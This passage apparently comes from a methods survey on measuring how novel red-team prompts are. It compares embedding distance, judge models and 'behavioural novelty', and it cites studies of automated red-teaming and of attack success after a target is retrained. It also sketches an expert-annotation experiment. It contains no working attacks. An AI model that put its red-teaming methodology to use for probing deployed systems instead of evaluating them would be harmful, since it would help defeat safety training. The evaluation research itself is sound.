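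### Asking a judge whether two items match

A judge model can compare two prompts without a taxonomy. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of a judge model on this task. In that study, people read borderline prompts and described in one sentence what each writer wanted. The judge model, Gemma 3 27B, then decided whether a machine-written description gave the same aim as the human one.

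On a sample of 100, the judge agreed with a domain expert in 74% of cases, while the expert and a second person agreed in 80%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here was about 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.48 for the judge and 0.60 for the two people. The difference could easily be sampling error. The human figure is the more important limit, because no judge can agree closely with people who often disagree with one another. Ferrao and colleagues chose difficult prompts, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

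The judge's decisions also depended on its instructions. In pilot runs, instructions that asked for close alignment with the human description led the judge to reject correct paraphrases for not matching its wording almost exactly. The final version told the judge to accept descriptions of the same underlying goal even if they differed in detail. That suited the team's purpose, but a judge given the same instructions in a novelty check might merge the requests about the present and the diary because both aim to "find something my sister hid".

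In other studies, judge models decided whether a single reply was harmful, and their agreement with people varied widely. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the kappa between the judge and people was 0.71, close to the 0.76 between people. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports 0.86 between a judge and people on whether a reply gave harmful help. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports values from 0.56 for ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), on mental health conversations, the judge agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of items, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39 because one verdict was so common that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly two thirds to four fifths of items.

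Judge models can disagree more about queries whose harm is less obvious. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judge models the same queries. On subjects such as regulated financial advice, the share of queries rated safe by each judge ranged from 13% to 81%, partly because one judge put most of these queries in a middle category for queries with both good and bad uses. On violence and similar harms, the share ranged only from 0% to 7%. The judges also changed some verdicts when the team paraphrased or translated a reply.

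Judges may share encoders' sensitivity to wording. Suppose an encoder misjudges 30% of pairs and a judge misjudges 20%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 6% of pairs. If both misjudge pairs of requests that share most of their words, both could be wrong on up to 20%, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation. Distinguishing these cases requires people to check pairs on which the two agree as well as pairs on which they differ.

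### Comparisons with distance on safety data

Few studies compare these alternatives with embedding distance on the same safety data. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that generated prompts could have a high average cosine distance while falling into only a few harm categories. In one example, all three prompts are about finding out where someone lives. The paper therefore also reports a "categorical distance" based on harm categories. The classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled the examples and also rewarded the generator during training, so its mistakes could affect both the prompts and their labels.

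Ferrao and colleagues found that when two people described the intent behind the same prompt, their descriptions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 under all-MiniLM-L6-v2. That is far below the thresholds of 0.85 to 0.95 that audits and filters commonly use to find duplicates, so most of these pairs would presumably count as different. However, some of the pairs reflect real disagreement about what the writer wanted, and 0.62 is hard to interpret because the study gives no average for descriptions of different prompts.

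Judge models don't always do better. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), which rated how harmful replies were, the best conventional metrics that compare a reply with reference texts outperformed prompted judges. The judges often gave high scores to replies that agreed to help but were useless. However, matching a reply to a known answer is easier than recognising a new harm, because the reference already contains what the metric has to match.

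Some researchers combine the methods. For example, *Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a weighted average of embedding diversity and a judge model's diversity score. The average alone does not show where the two scores disagree.

### Novelty as a new failure

A prompt can also count as new if it still makes the target fail after developers have fixed everything that the reference set exposed:

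behavioural novelty of x = failure rate on x after training the target on R

Suppose the household assistant helps with the question about the hidden present, and its developers train it to refuse. If it then refuses that question every time but still helps with the reworded version in 7 of 10 attempts, the rewording has a behavioural novelty of 0.7. If it also refuses the question about the diary, that question scores 0, even though it is the only test of the rule against prying. Behavioural novelty can therefore help find remaining weaknesses, but it can't show which harms a set covers.

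Yun and colleagues make this comparison between whole sets. Prompts from their method succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on GFlowNets prompts, while GFlowNets prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on theirs. Their prompts evidently exposed failures that training on the GFlowNets prompts had not fixed. The 0.07% rate is harder to interpret, because a target that refuses everything would produce it too. A tester should also check how each trained target handles harmless requests.

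*Auto-RT* (2025) reports semantic diversity alongside a similar measure, the attack success rate that remains after the target is defended against the first round of strategies. Such results apply to one target trained in one way, and can change with a new version of the model.

### Why distance is still worth computing

Measuring embedding distance takes much less computation than using a judge model to compare every pair of prompts. Comparing 1,000 new prompts with an archive of 10,000 would take a judge model 10 million comparisons. An encoder needs to process only 11,000 texts, and the distances can then be calculated with simple arithmetic. If the builder sends the judge only the 20 nearest archived prompts for each new one, the number of judge comparisons falls to 20,000. This shortlist will miss an archived prompt that seeks the same harm in very different words, so it should also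 include some prompts from the same harm category or a random sample.

Measuring embedding distance also doesn't require a list of harms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* cites research in which prompts under the single label "violent wrongdoing" separated into groups such as practical planning and fictional role-play. Counting categories would miss these differences. The groups may differ more in format than in harm, but a reviewer can check this by reading a few prompts from each.

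The most useful prompts to review are those whose embedding distances don't match their labels. If two close prompts have different labels, one may be mislabelled, or one may express a new harm in familiar words. A prompt far from everything else in its category may be a rewording of a known harm, or a harm that the taxonomy lacks. Distance can only identify these prompts, so a person has to read them to decide which explanation is right.

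### A study that would test distance directly

No published study appears to have compared distances between red-team prompts with experts' judgments of whether the prompts seek the same harm. The design that Frias used for reversed instructions could be adapted to do this. Researchers would start with 150 prompts and write four variants of each, all of about the same length. The household question "How can I find out where my sister hid my birthday present?" has 12 words, and so does each of these variants:

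| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same harm** | "How could I find out where my sister put my birthday gift?" | "A surprise gift is stashed at home. Help me track it down." |
| **Different harm** | "How can I find out where my sister hid her private diary?" | "A relative's journal is stashed at home. Help me read it secretly." |

Pairing each original with its variants gives 600 pairs. Three experts would judge every pair without seeing the distances, the category labels or one another's answers. They would say separately whether the two prompts involve the same harm, the same kind of victim and the same means, with the option of "cannot tell". Their majority verdict would replace the writer's intention. At two minutes a judgment, this would take 60 hours of expert time. Ferrao and colleagues had all their annotators label a shared pilot set of 30 prompts before finalising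 the guidelines, and a similar pilot would be sensible here.

The researchers would then compute distances with several encoders that differ in known ways, for example all-mpnet-base-v2, whose vectors are well spread; BGE, which was sensitive to length on Reddit comments; and E5-Mistral-7B, which is anisotropic. They would add character overlap and difference in length as simple baselines, and would use judge models from at least two companies.

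The main result for each method would be the probability that it gives a larger distance to a pair with different harms than to a pair with the same harm, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers should calculate this separately for close wording, for distant wording, and for the hardest case, which compares pairs with different harms in close wording to pairs with the same harm in distant wording. With 150 pairs on each side and a true value of 0.7, the margin of error would be about 0.06 if the pairs were independent. But several pairs share an original, so the analysis should resample whole groups of variants.

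If a method scored 0.8 with wording held constant but 0.3 in the hardest case, its vectors would contain information about harm that wording usually outweighs, and training on the experts' judgments might help. A score near 0.5 even with wording held constant would suggest that plain distance carries almost no usable information about harm in such prompts.

Pairs written for an experiment may differ from those in real test sets, so the researchers should add a few hundred pairs from existing benchmarks, with equal numbers at small, medium and large distances. They could also run every prompt several times on several target models to see whether distance predicts new failures better than it predicts new harms.

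A further test would check whether reviewers can use distance to find a harm missing from the taxonomy. Researchers would take 1,000 labelled prompts, 20 of them from one category, and delete that category from the list. Reviewers would then read 50 prompts chosen at random, the 50 farthest from the examples of the remaining categories, and 50 that a judge model assigns to none of those categories. Random reading would find one of the 20 on average, so finding five or more by distance would be a clear gain. The researchers should repeat the test with several hidden categories, because a harm with its own vocabulary will be much easier to find than one like prying, which can share nearly all its words with a harm already on the list.
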